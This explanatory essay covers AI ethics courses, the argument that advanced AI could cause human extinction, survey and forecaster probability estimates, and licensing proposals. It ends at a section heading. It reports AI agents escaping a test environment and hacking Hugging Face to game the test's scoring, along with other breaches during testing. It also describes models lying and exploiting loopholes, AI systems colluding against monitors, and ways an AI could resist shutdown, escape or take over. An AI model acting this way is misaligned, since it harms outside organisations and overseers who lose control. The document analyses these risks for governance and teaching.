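# Avoiding extinction from advanced AI: the governance proposals and the ethical frameworks taught in AI ethics

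## How AI ethics courses raise the question of extinction

AI ethics is the part of applied ethics about how people should build, use and regulate artificial intelligence. Most of the field concerns systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants or recommends news. A smaller part concerns advanced AI, meaning systems at least as generally capable as the best that exist today. That includes any future superintelligence, an AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Some researchers think such systems could kill everyone. If there is a real chance that they are right, governments and companies need rules about who may build which systems. They also need a way to decide how much certain loss to accept to reduce an uncertain danger.

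*Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Wu's syllabus for an introductory undergraduate course (COMP1944) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, includes the question "What are the ethical frameworks needed to avoid extinction?" The question comes near the end of the course description, after fake news bots, drone warfare, vanishing jobs, biased algorithms, deepfakes and automated hedge funds. Wu asks it right after asking how human civilization will survive the rise of AI and what the new rules are, and then asks about the responsibilities of engineers and entrepreneurs.

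### The Hong Kong syllabus

Wu lists thirteen topics. The course begins with fairness, accountability and the job market, then turns to misinformation and bias. Superintelligence first appears in the fifth topic, as one of several senses of "AI" that students should learn to distinguish. The seventh covers the classical ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; consequentialism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which focuses on character. Privacy, propaganda, machine creativity and artificial intimacy follow. The last topic is the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most cognitive work.

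Under that last heading, students consider whether humans will go extinct, live as pets in a zoo, upload themselves or merge with AIs. The zoo would be a catastrophe even if nobody died. Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die from a given cause. Existential risk also includes permanent disempowerment and collapse, so it would cover humans kept in a zoo. A policy that prevents extinction could therefore still leave people permanently disempowered.

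The seventh topic also includes the strong claim that purely rule-based AI ethics will fail. Wu gives no argument for it, which is normal in a syllabus. A common argument is that nobody can write a rule in advance for every situation a machine will meet, and that a system that learns its behaviour from data does not work by following a list of rules anyway. The next topic is about embedding ethics into AIs themselves, so the claim seems to concern rules for machines. Rules for companies would not necessarily fail too, because a regulator who can refuse permission does not need to have foreseen every case.

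His own answer is to raise AI systems the way people raise children. The course's required text is his *Artificial Children* (2022), and he has since made the same comparison for general readers in *Raising AI*. On this view, the examples people set for AI systems matter at least as much as any code of conduct, which fits the syllabus's doubts about rules.

Comparing AI training to raising a child helps explain how a learning system picks up bad habits, but it is less reassuring about extinction. Children often develop goals their parents did not intend. The equivalent in AI is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Families survive this because no child is more capable than every adult, and because schools, neighbours and courts can step in when parents fail. With a superintelligence, the same failure could lead to loss of control, in which people can no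 longer correct, restrict or shut down the system. Good training might make this less likely, but people would still have to decide whether to build the system at all and what to do if the training goes wrong.

### What surveys of the curriculum counted

It is hard to establish how unusual COMP1944 is. Several researchers have surveyed what AI ethics courses teach, but they did not design their categories to show whether a course covers extinction.

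*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020), the earliest of these surveys, covered computing in general. It analysed 115 technology ethics syllabi that instructors had contributed to a public collection. For *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), the same researchers selected the courses specific to AI and added others from leading American computer science departments. The resulting sample had 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 American universities, along with 20 technical courses that included some ethics.

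Three studies are more recent. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) coded 24 syllabi from 2023 to 2025, found through Google searches. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) examined 3,395 computing syllabi from India's top-ranked engineering institutions and found substantive AI ethics content in 75 of them (2.21 percent). *AI ethics education* (Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues), a review that *Information Processing and Management* accepted in March 2026, narrowed 50,766 database records to 43 publications about teaching AI ethics.

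| Survey | Material | Most common topic | Nearest category to extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrett and colleagues | 31 American AI ethics courses | Bias: 87% of courses | Future of AI: 26% |
| Hooper | 24 syllabi, 285 coded topics | Present applications and their harms: 127 topics | AGI, the singularity and other future scenarios: 9 topics |
| Mittal and colleagues | 75 Indian computing courses | Privacy, law and data governance: 42% of courses | AI safety and robustness: 16% |
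| Hillis and colleagues | 43 publications on teaching | Foundational ethics: 31 publications | Security and safety: 9 publications |

None of the four has a separate count for extinction, and the last column is a poor substitute. Garrett and colleagues put superintelligence and the singularity (a hypothetical point at which machine progress escapes human control) under "Future of AI", together with the future of human jobs. But they put the potential existential threat of AI under philosophy and morality, along with human dignity and the meaning of life. That category appeared in 45 percent of the courses. A course could therefore discuss extinction at length without being among the 26 percent counted under "Future of AI", or be counted there because of one class on employment.

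Hooper comes closest to giving a usable number. Nine of 285 topics, or about 3 percent, fall in a category that groups the governance of AGI with the singularity and is separate from practical governance, so the figure mixes policy with speculation. Each topic counted only once per syllabus, so a single instructor could not have inflated it. However, Hooper aimed to measure how much courses teach about AI's environmental effects, and the study covers only two dozen courses. Hooper does think the subject belongs in the curriculum, and includes superintelligence, existential risk and global coordination in a checklist for teachers at the end of the paper.

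In the Indian study, "AI safety" has its everyday engineering meaning of reliability, resistance to inputs designed to fool a system, and secure behaviour in the field, so the twelve or so courses that cover it are weak evidence about whether extinction is taught. Time is probably the bigger constraint. Mittal and colleagues found that 60 percent of the 75 courses gave AI ethics a single session, and only 7 percent were about AI ethics throughout. In a single session, superintelligence has to share the time with topics such as privacy law, whatever the instructor thinks of it. American technical courses were similar in 2020, when most of those sampled left ethics to the last two classes and one scheduled it only "if time allows".

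Hillis and colleagues describe bias and fairness, social impact and privacy as the most frequently taught topics, although their table ranks foundational ethics first and bias and fairness second, with 27 publications, and lists 15 for privacy. Their "social impact" category includes future implications, so it could include extinction. Trust and human oversight, which covers human control of AI systems, appears in two of the 43 publications. This figure may be more relevant, since anyone worried about loss of control would want students to learn about human oversight even if extinction were never mentioned.

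The percentages are also hard to compare. Bias appears in 87 percent of the American ethics courses and 18 percent of the Indian ones. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in priorities, but a semester-long ethics course has room for far more topics than one lecture in a machine learning course, and the research teams defined their categories differently. Garrett and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as a strong signal of importance. The surveys support the modest claim that present-day harms get most of the time where universities teach AI ethics, but they do not show that extinction is missing. They are also getting old, since all the material dates from the summer of 2025 or before.

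Philosophers writing for each other have sometimes struck a different balance. *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of S. Matthew Liao's 2020 anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes seventeen essays in four parts, with one part devoted to the long-term impact of superintelligence. The reviewer complains that the book neglects broader social impacts. Critics of the focus on extinction make much the same complaint about the wider debate.

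### Courses that start from existential risk

A few courses instead begin with the survival of humanity. One such course, taught by the same philosopher at the University of Groningen and LMU Munich, follows *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Students study asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and lasting dystopias. Unaligned AI takes up one of the sixteen planned sessions, about the same share as AGI safety has in COMP1944, where it is one of thirteen topics.

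The courses differ in what they teach alongside the question of extinction. The Groningen and Munich students reach AI after weeks of comparing ways civilization might end, and after a session on the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. The AI session is meant to dispel the idea that the worry is about killer robots or machines becoming sentient. Two sessions after that, the students discuss whether anyone can delay a dangerous technology, and whether that would be desirable. Students in Hong Kong reach the question with a better grounding in ethical theory and in how AI already affects people, but with less practice in thinking about very large, very uncertain losses.

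The course plan also includes an unusual exam. Students read a list of statements about the course material and give each one a probability of being true. The mark depends on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the truth *o*, where *o* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is 99 percent sure of a falsehood adds nearly a full point to the sum for that statement. When the teacher tried 25 fairly hard statements on a class in Munich, about half the students scored worse than if they had answered 50 percent throughout. Forecasting human extinction is harder than judging statements whose answers are known, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that had understated the risk.

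A philosophy course from the autumn of 2023, "Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future", went further and spent all fifteen weeks on AI. It began with how the technology works, then covered the risks, superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis, which claims that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system need not be benevolent. One week covered the morality of high-risk technologies, another asked whether we owe anything to the future, and the last covered governance and regulation. One early reader of the syllabus objected that nearly all the required reading came from a single point of view, and asked whether students would be able to tell settled fact from the instructor's best guess. That worry is reasonable for any course in this area, including one that omits extinction.

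### Two meanings of "framework"

Wu asks for ethical frameworks, which are general accounts of how to tell right choices from wrong ones. They do not stop anyone from building anything. A governance framework is a set of rules and institutions that determines who may build what, and under which conditions. Avoiding extinction would presumably take some of both, and the two are easy to confuse.

In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) present a short teaching unit built around a similar distinction. They treat AI ethics as principles, and AI policy as normative preferences that an institution enforces within a jurisdiction. The institution can be a company or a state, so a chatbot's content policy counts as AI policy. They think computer science degrees leave out policy almost entirely. In their assignment, students choose an AI model and either tune it to follow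 an ethical principle or break its existing safeguards. This seems a quick way to teach students that adopting a principle doesn't ensure that a system will follow it.

The unit was only three lectures long, and its effects were limited. Weichert and colleagues surveyed 44 graduate students before it and 30 after it, and found statistically significant changes on 6 of 14 statements. Afterward, students were more worried about AI's ethical impact and more confident about discussing regulation.

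A rule about training compute shows how governance and ethical frameworks depend on each other. Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and use it as a rough gauge of a model's scale. As all or part of a governance framework, a government could require a licence for any training run above a certain number of FLOP. Officials could apply that rule without having any moral theory. But somebody has to choose the number and explain to a patient waiting for a new drug why licensing has delayed a model that might have helped find it.

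One ethical framework for deciding whether to delay advanced AI is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a year's delay would certainly lose the world one unit of benefit but would lower the risk of extinction by one in a thousand. The delay is then worth it if extinction is more than a thousand times as bad as losing that unit, which most people would quickly accept. If the delay lowers the risk by only one in a billion, extinction must be more than a billion times as bad, and many people begin to distrust the method, the probability or both. Others would object before doing the calculation, on the ground that a company has no right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it, whatever the expected value.

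## The argument that AI could cause extinction, and the probabilities attached to it

Any calculation about delaying advanced AI needs a probability that the technology would otherwise kill everyone, and most people who offer one have a particular argument in mind. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Other researchers at the institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a shorter version. It comes down to four premises:

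1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems may have goals that do not match what people want.
3. A system with such goals would gain from acquiring resources and from not being stopped.
4. People could not then correct it or shut it down.

If all four are true, AI could permanently disempower humanity, and extinction would be a real possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques *would* kill everyone. Their claim requires mismatched goals to be close to certain, while the weaker argument requires them only to be likely enough to worry about. Someone can reject the book's conclusion and still think the weaker argument is a good reason for caution.

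### Whether people will build such systems

Leading companies are trying to make the first premise true. Scher and colleagues point out that many openly aim to surpass people at all cognitive tasks, and that in about five years AI systems went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI's abilities are not limited to the human level, according to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A data centre can be far larger than a human brain and use far more power than the brain's roughly twenty watts.

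AI progress could also speed itself up. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement. Scher and colleagues think this could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A sceptic can reply that the feedback loop might stall, because good ideas get harder to find as a field matures and experiments need chips and time, which better software cannot supply. This seems to me a better objection to a sudden jump than to the premise itself, since superintelligence could still arrive slowly. But a slow arrival would give people much longer to notice that something was going wrong.

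AI researchers expect highly capable machines sooner than they used to. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016, asks when there will be an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. But the date researchers gave for automating every occupation was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that researchers' views on either date are not very settled.

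### Whether the goals would match

Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system's behaviour scores well. Nobody can read the system's goals from its weights or install a particular goal by editing the weights by hand. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved even much easier problems. Users can still talk models into giving answers that the developers tried to block, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks.

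One counterargument is that present systems mostly do what people ask, and companies have a strong commercial reason to keep it that way, because few customers want a product that ignores instructions. Developers may also fix many faults as they find them. However, commercial pressure only leads companies to fix faults that somebody notices. If a system behaved well only during testing, customers would have no reason to reject it until it misbehaved in use.

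An AI system's goals could also be imperfect without being lethal. People live alongside companies and governments whose aims differ from their own. A mismatch would lead to catastrophe only if the system pursued a goal that conflicted with human survival, or was so powerful that it could kill us as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

### Why a system would resist being stopped

A system pursuing almost any long-term aim does better with more money and computing power, and it cannot achieve the aim if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even if it does not hate anyone or fear death. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals give a reason to take the same intermediate steps.

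This reasoning is much weaker for a system with a small, finite task. Software that has to finish a translation by noon has little use for a second data centre. Whether instrumental convergence is a danger therefore depends on whether developers build agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They do, because customers want to hand over long tasks. A system could also seek a great deal of money and still have no reason to attack the people who supply it, because it can get resources through trade as well as theft.

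An incident in July 2026 bears on both the goals and the methods of such agents. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and to outwit it.

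OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, but they broke into that company's systems as a means of getting a good test result. This is roughly the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts. However, the test was about hacking, so a break-in was less surprising than it would have been from an agent booking flights. The findings do not show that the agents sought lasting power or tried to survive. The breach shows that one company's containment failed against agents far short of superintelligence. It is no evidence that anyone has yet built a system beyond human control, since people discovered and investigated it.

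Cooperation among AI systems may matter most. One natural safeguard against a dangerous AI system is to have other AI systems monitor it, and this works badly if they cooperate with it instead.

### Whether people could still correct it

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down what prominent people have claimed about AI risk, records Yudkowsky's fairly concrete account of how a system would escape. Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet, so a system that could find security flaws could get out on its own, and security has human as well as technical weak points. The study contrasts his claims with those of a critic who calls arguments for existential risk untestable and self-contradictory. That criticism is only partly fair, because researchers can test whether systems find security flaws, or whether they leave an isolated environment when doing so would help them.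 The July breach was an unplanned test of that kind. But nobody can safely test whether an escaped superintelligence could defeat everyone's efforts to stop it.

An AI system that reached the internet would also still be a long way from taking over the world, because it would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people provide. International Business Times quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that AI could do enormous harm without factories by persuading people, designing viruses and launching cyberattacks. But a system that depended on people to run its power stations would have a good reason to keep those people alive, at least until robots could do the work.

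Some also hope that a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting, but a system capable of planning a takeover would have every reason to avoid giving a warning. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest failures to appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from them, so people could not learn by trial and error. I think this is the least certain part of the argument, because it depends on how people would fare against a kind of system nobody has encountered.

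Even a successful takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. Scher and colleagues say it "plausibly" would, either because the AI killed people to stop them building a rival, or because it pursued some other goal that left no room for them. Wu describes another possibility, in which humans live on as pets in a zoo. People could also lose control gradually, without a takeover, by handing over decisions one at a time.

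### How the premises combine

The probability of the whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its four premises, each estimated given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives each premise 80 percent gets 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 50 percent each the product is about 6 percent, and at 20 percent each it is 0.16 percent. So two people whose estimates differ fourfold on every premise, at 80 and 20 percent, differ by a factor of 256 on the conclusion.

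Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, did a more careful version of this calculation, letting the probability at each step vary over a wide range, and estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent. Bates argues that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. That may be true, but someone who has to decide now, without knowing which world this is, still faces the average risk. If the risk were equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.2 percent, for example, the average would be about 10 percent, even though half of the possible worlds would be fairly safe.

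The result of any such calculation also depends on how the author divides up the argument. Adding steps tends to lower the resulting probability, as does leaving out other routes to the same disaster.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Most people who give a probability did not calculate it by multiplying other probabilities. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents. AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents a variant that asked either about the next hundred years or about human inability to control AI. The median for each of the three questions was 5 or 10 percent, according to AI Impacts'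 *FAQ* on its methods.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent, Portfolio reports, and the mean had risen by about two percentage points to 18.3 percent. The doubling overstates the change in opinion. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median a long way. The median only just reached 10 percent, since 51 percent of respondents across the three variants gave that figure or higher.

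Worry about AI probably made some researchers more willing to reply. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people, and about 10 percent replied, down from 15 percent in 2023. However, the invitation does not mention risk, and in 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the 2023 result did not come from researchers already committed to worrying about AI. For comparison, people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began.

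A bigger problem is that the question asked respondents about existential risk as a whole, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total. Headlines about a 10 percent chance of extinction leave out this distinction.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction separately. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters worked through a four-stage process from June to October 2022 that was designed to reward accuracy. They included AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor generalists had materially changed the other side's views after four months, even though participants also had incentives to share their best arguments.

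The organisers have since asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents were asked for separate forecasts under slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and under rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

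| Who answered, and when | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

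Extinction would have to be less likely than the lesser catastrophe, so the 2026 figures are upper limits on the probability those experts would give to extinction by 2100, at least if everyone dies within a five-year period. The 2022 tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so its superforecasters might well give a different number today.

Several people who work or have worked at AI companies have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at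 about half. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

These people know the technology well, but they are not a representative sample. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who was also interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

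People often put the risk at 10 percent, and language models give similar estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models and found a median of 10.0 percent, with nine-tenths of the estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The AI researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models' agreement does not confirm the figure, because they learned from text in which people had often already said 10 percent.

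### Whether "low-probability" is the right word

Discussions of extinction often call it a low-probability, high-impact event, which fits the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent but not an estimate of 10 percent. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 260 by 2100 or, spread evenly, about 1 in 20,000 a year. Scher and colleagues say that societies routinely take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against dangers far less deadly than extinction and hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent. Even 1 in 260 is far higher than the one-in-a-billion chances that make people distrust expected value as a method.

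People may not mean the numbers they give, though. In one experiment, respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that somebody whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5, and that it knows of only one experiment that found the effect. The reply is reasonable, but such a large difference from changing how the question is asked is still some reason to doubt the numbers.

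A high estimate does not settle what to do, either. In the December 2024 survey, 34 percent of researchers favoured faster AI progress over the next five years, 34 percent favoured slower progress, and 29 percent favoured the current pace. By November 2026, another survey had found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may have shifted, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

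### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use any of these figures. They accept that anyone may guess, and that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an unfounded number does not provide one.

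They consider three ways to support a probability. One is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing in the past resembles the creation of a superintelligence, and the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution tells us very little about whether people would lose control of one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability, but only for today's technology, which is not what people are worried about.

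Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a tested theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

That leaves judgement, which people might trust in a forecaster with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that records cannot reveal who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1 percent. The floor matters only for a fraction ε of the questions. On those it costs about ε per question under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The average gap between the two is therefore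 about ε². Because luck averages out only with the square root of the number of questions, *N*, it takes

N ~ 1/ε⁴

questions to tell them apart, or about a hundred million. With the Brier score the gap is about ε³, and *N* rises to about 1/ε⁶, a trillion.

These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by my arithmetic roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score. With a floor of 10 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Track records are therefore nearly useless for choosing between 1 percent and one in a million, but they could expose a forecaster who habitually said 10 percent about things that almost never happen. I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody knows whether skill at everyday questions carries over to extinction.

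Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. AI Impacts' finding about respondents who had barely considered the subject does not rule this out, because it concerns who took the survey, not who entered the field. Debate does not seem to correct the bias. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

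Even a sound estimate might not help much, because people disagree about which probabilities are reassuring. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put the chance of doom at 15 percent and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists.

### Replies

AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough and that nobody should act on the exact figures. But it defends collecting them, partly because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show this is false. It also points out that every policy relies on a guess about the future. A government that leaves AI alone is guessing that the danger is small, and it is better to state that guess openly.

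A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a sharper objection, that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. The essay concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which it says would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader fairly asks whether the policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a moral claim about who should bear the harm from a mistake, and no forecast could establish it. Advocates of the precautionary principle put the burden on whoever opposes the limits.

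Another reader pointed out that someone deciding on a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, which a single probability of doom does not show, however accurate it is. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody acts and subtract the risk that would remain under the policy. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger, and the companies that build the systems also work to make them controllable. The 2026 forecasts of 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress come closest to what a government would need. But a world in which progress is slow because the technology is difficult differs from one in which a government has slowed it, and the forecasters did not estimate how far a licence or a treaty could lower the risk from 10 percent towards 2.

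## Licensing: permission before training or release

A company in the United States can train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, without asking the government. Under licensing, it would need permission before training or releasing one, and would have to show that the model was safe enough. If the evidence was inconclusive, the government would refuse permission. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI.

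### How a licence would work

Most proposals require a licence when planned training compute exceeds a threshold, because a company can check that figure in advance but cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. A law can also require a licence for a smaller model if tests show that it can, for example, break into well-defended computers, but those tests can only happen after the model has been trained.

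A company above the threshold would ideally apply twice. Before training, it would describe the planned scale, the protection against theft of the weights, the abilities it expects and the test results that would make it stop training partway. Before release, it would submit the finished model's test results, its safeguards and a plan for who gets access. Requiring only the second application is simpler, but the regulator would then not be involved during the months when only the company is using the model.

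The developer knows the model best, but it also gains the most if the model passes the tests. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, but a licensing authority could send in outside testers even if the company objected.

The hardest part is the standard for a pass. A regulator could refuse any model with an ability on a prohibited list, or weigh a model's benefits against its risks. It could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a stated limit. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance, per task, that the model tries to escape its developer's control. If testers run *N* independent tasks and see no attempt, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about

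3/*N*

because (1 − *p*)^*N* falls to 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*N*. They would therefore need about three million clean runs. Even then, a model that carried out a billion tasks a day might make up to a thousand attempts daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is exactly what people worried about misalignment doubt.

A licence would come with conditions, such as security standards, deadlines for reporting incidents and a new application after any major change. If the company broke these conditions, or if new evidence of danger appeared, the regulator could suspend the licence. The company would then have to switch off any model running on its own servers, which is easy soon after release but much harder once hospitals and banks depend on the model.

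### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing point out that other dangerous industries already work this way. An American drug company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new drug on volunteers, and approval before it sells it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before passengers can fly in it, and engineers aim to keep the chance of any catastrophic failure below about one in a billion per flight hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must authorise a reactor before anyone builds it, and one of its benchmarks is at most one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

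Engineers calculate the first of those numbers from the failure rates of separately tested parts, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. Decades of crash investigations have taught them which combinations of failures matter. A language model has no such parts, and nobody can check its weights for faults one by one. There is no agreed test that would show a model is safe, although testers can discover that it is dangerous.

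Unlike an experimental drug in a locked freezer, AI can also do harm before anyone sells it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several accidents during testing. OpenAI's models reached four public services besides Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in its test setup gave it internet access. A licence that covered only release would have prevented none of these. Nuclear reactors are a better comparison than drugs, because the danger begins when the operator switches the reactor on, and the operator needs permission before then.

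Regulators of drugs and aircraft have also learned from disasters. In 1938, Congress began requiring drug companies to show that new products were safe, the year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. An AI regulator could learn the same way from a large cyberattack, but not from a loss of control that killed everyone, so it would have to get that part of the standard right without evidence from an earlier disaster.

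### Where the idea came from

Licensing became a prominent proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said governments should instead regulate particular uses of AI.

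Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models need special treatment because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and the technology spreads quickly. They proposed that the government set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance. Because fines punish a company after the fact, they also suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one.

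In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, companies would have to manage risks, test before release and report incidents, and the body could audit them. The same regulator would therefore oversee two quite different dangers, and one that is good at catching biased face-matching software might not be good at judging whether a model could escape.

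The same senators introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. It would have required the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems and barred companies from releasing one unless they took part. In March 2026, Sanders also proposed something close to licensing in a U.S. Senate bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* quotes him as saying those safeguards meant government review and approval of AI products before release.

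### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

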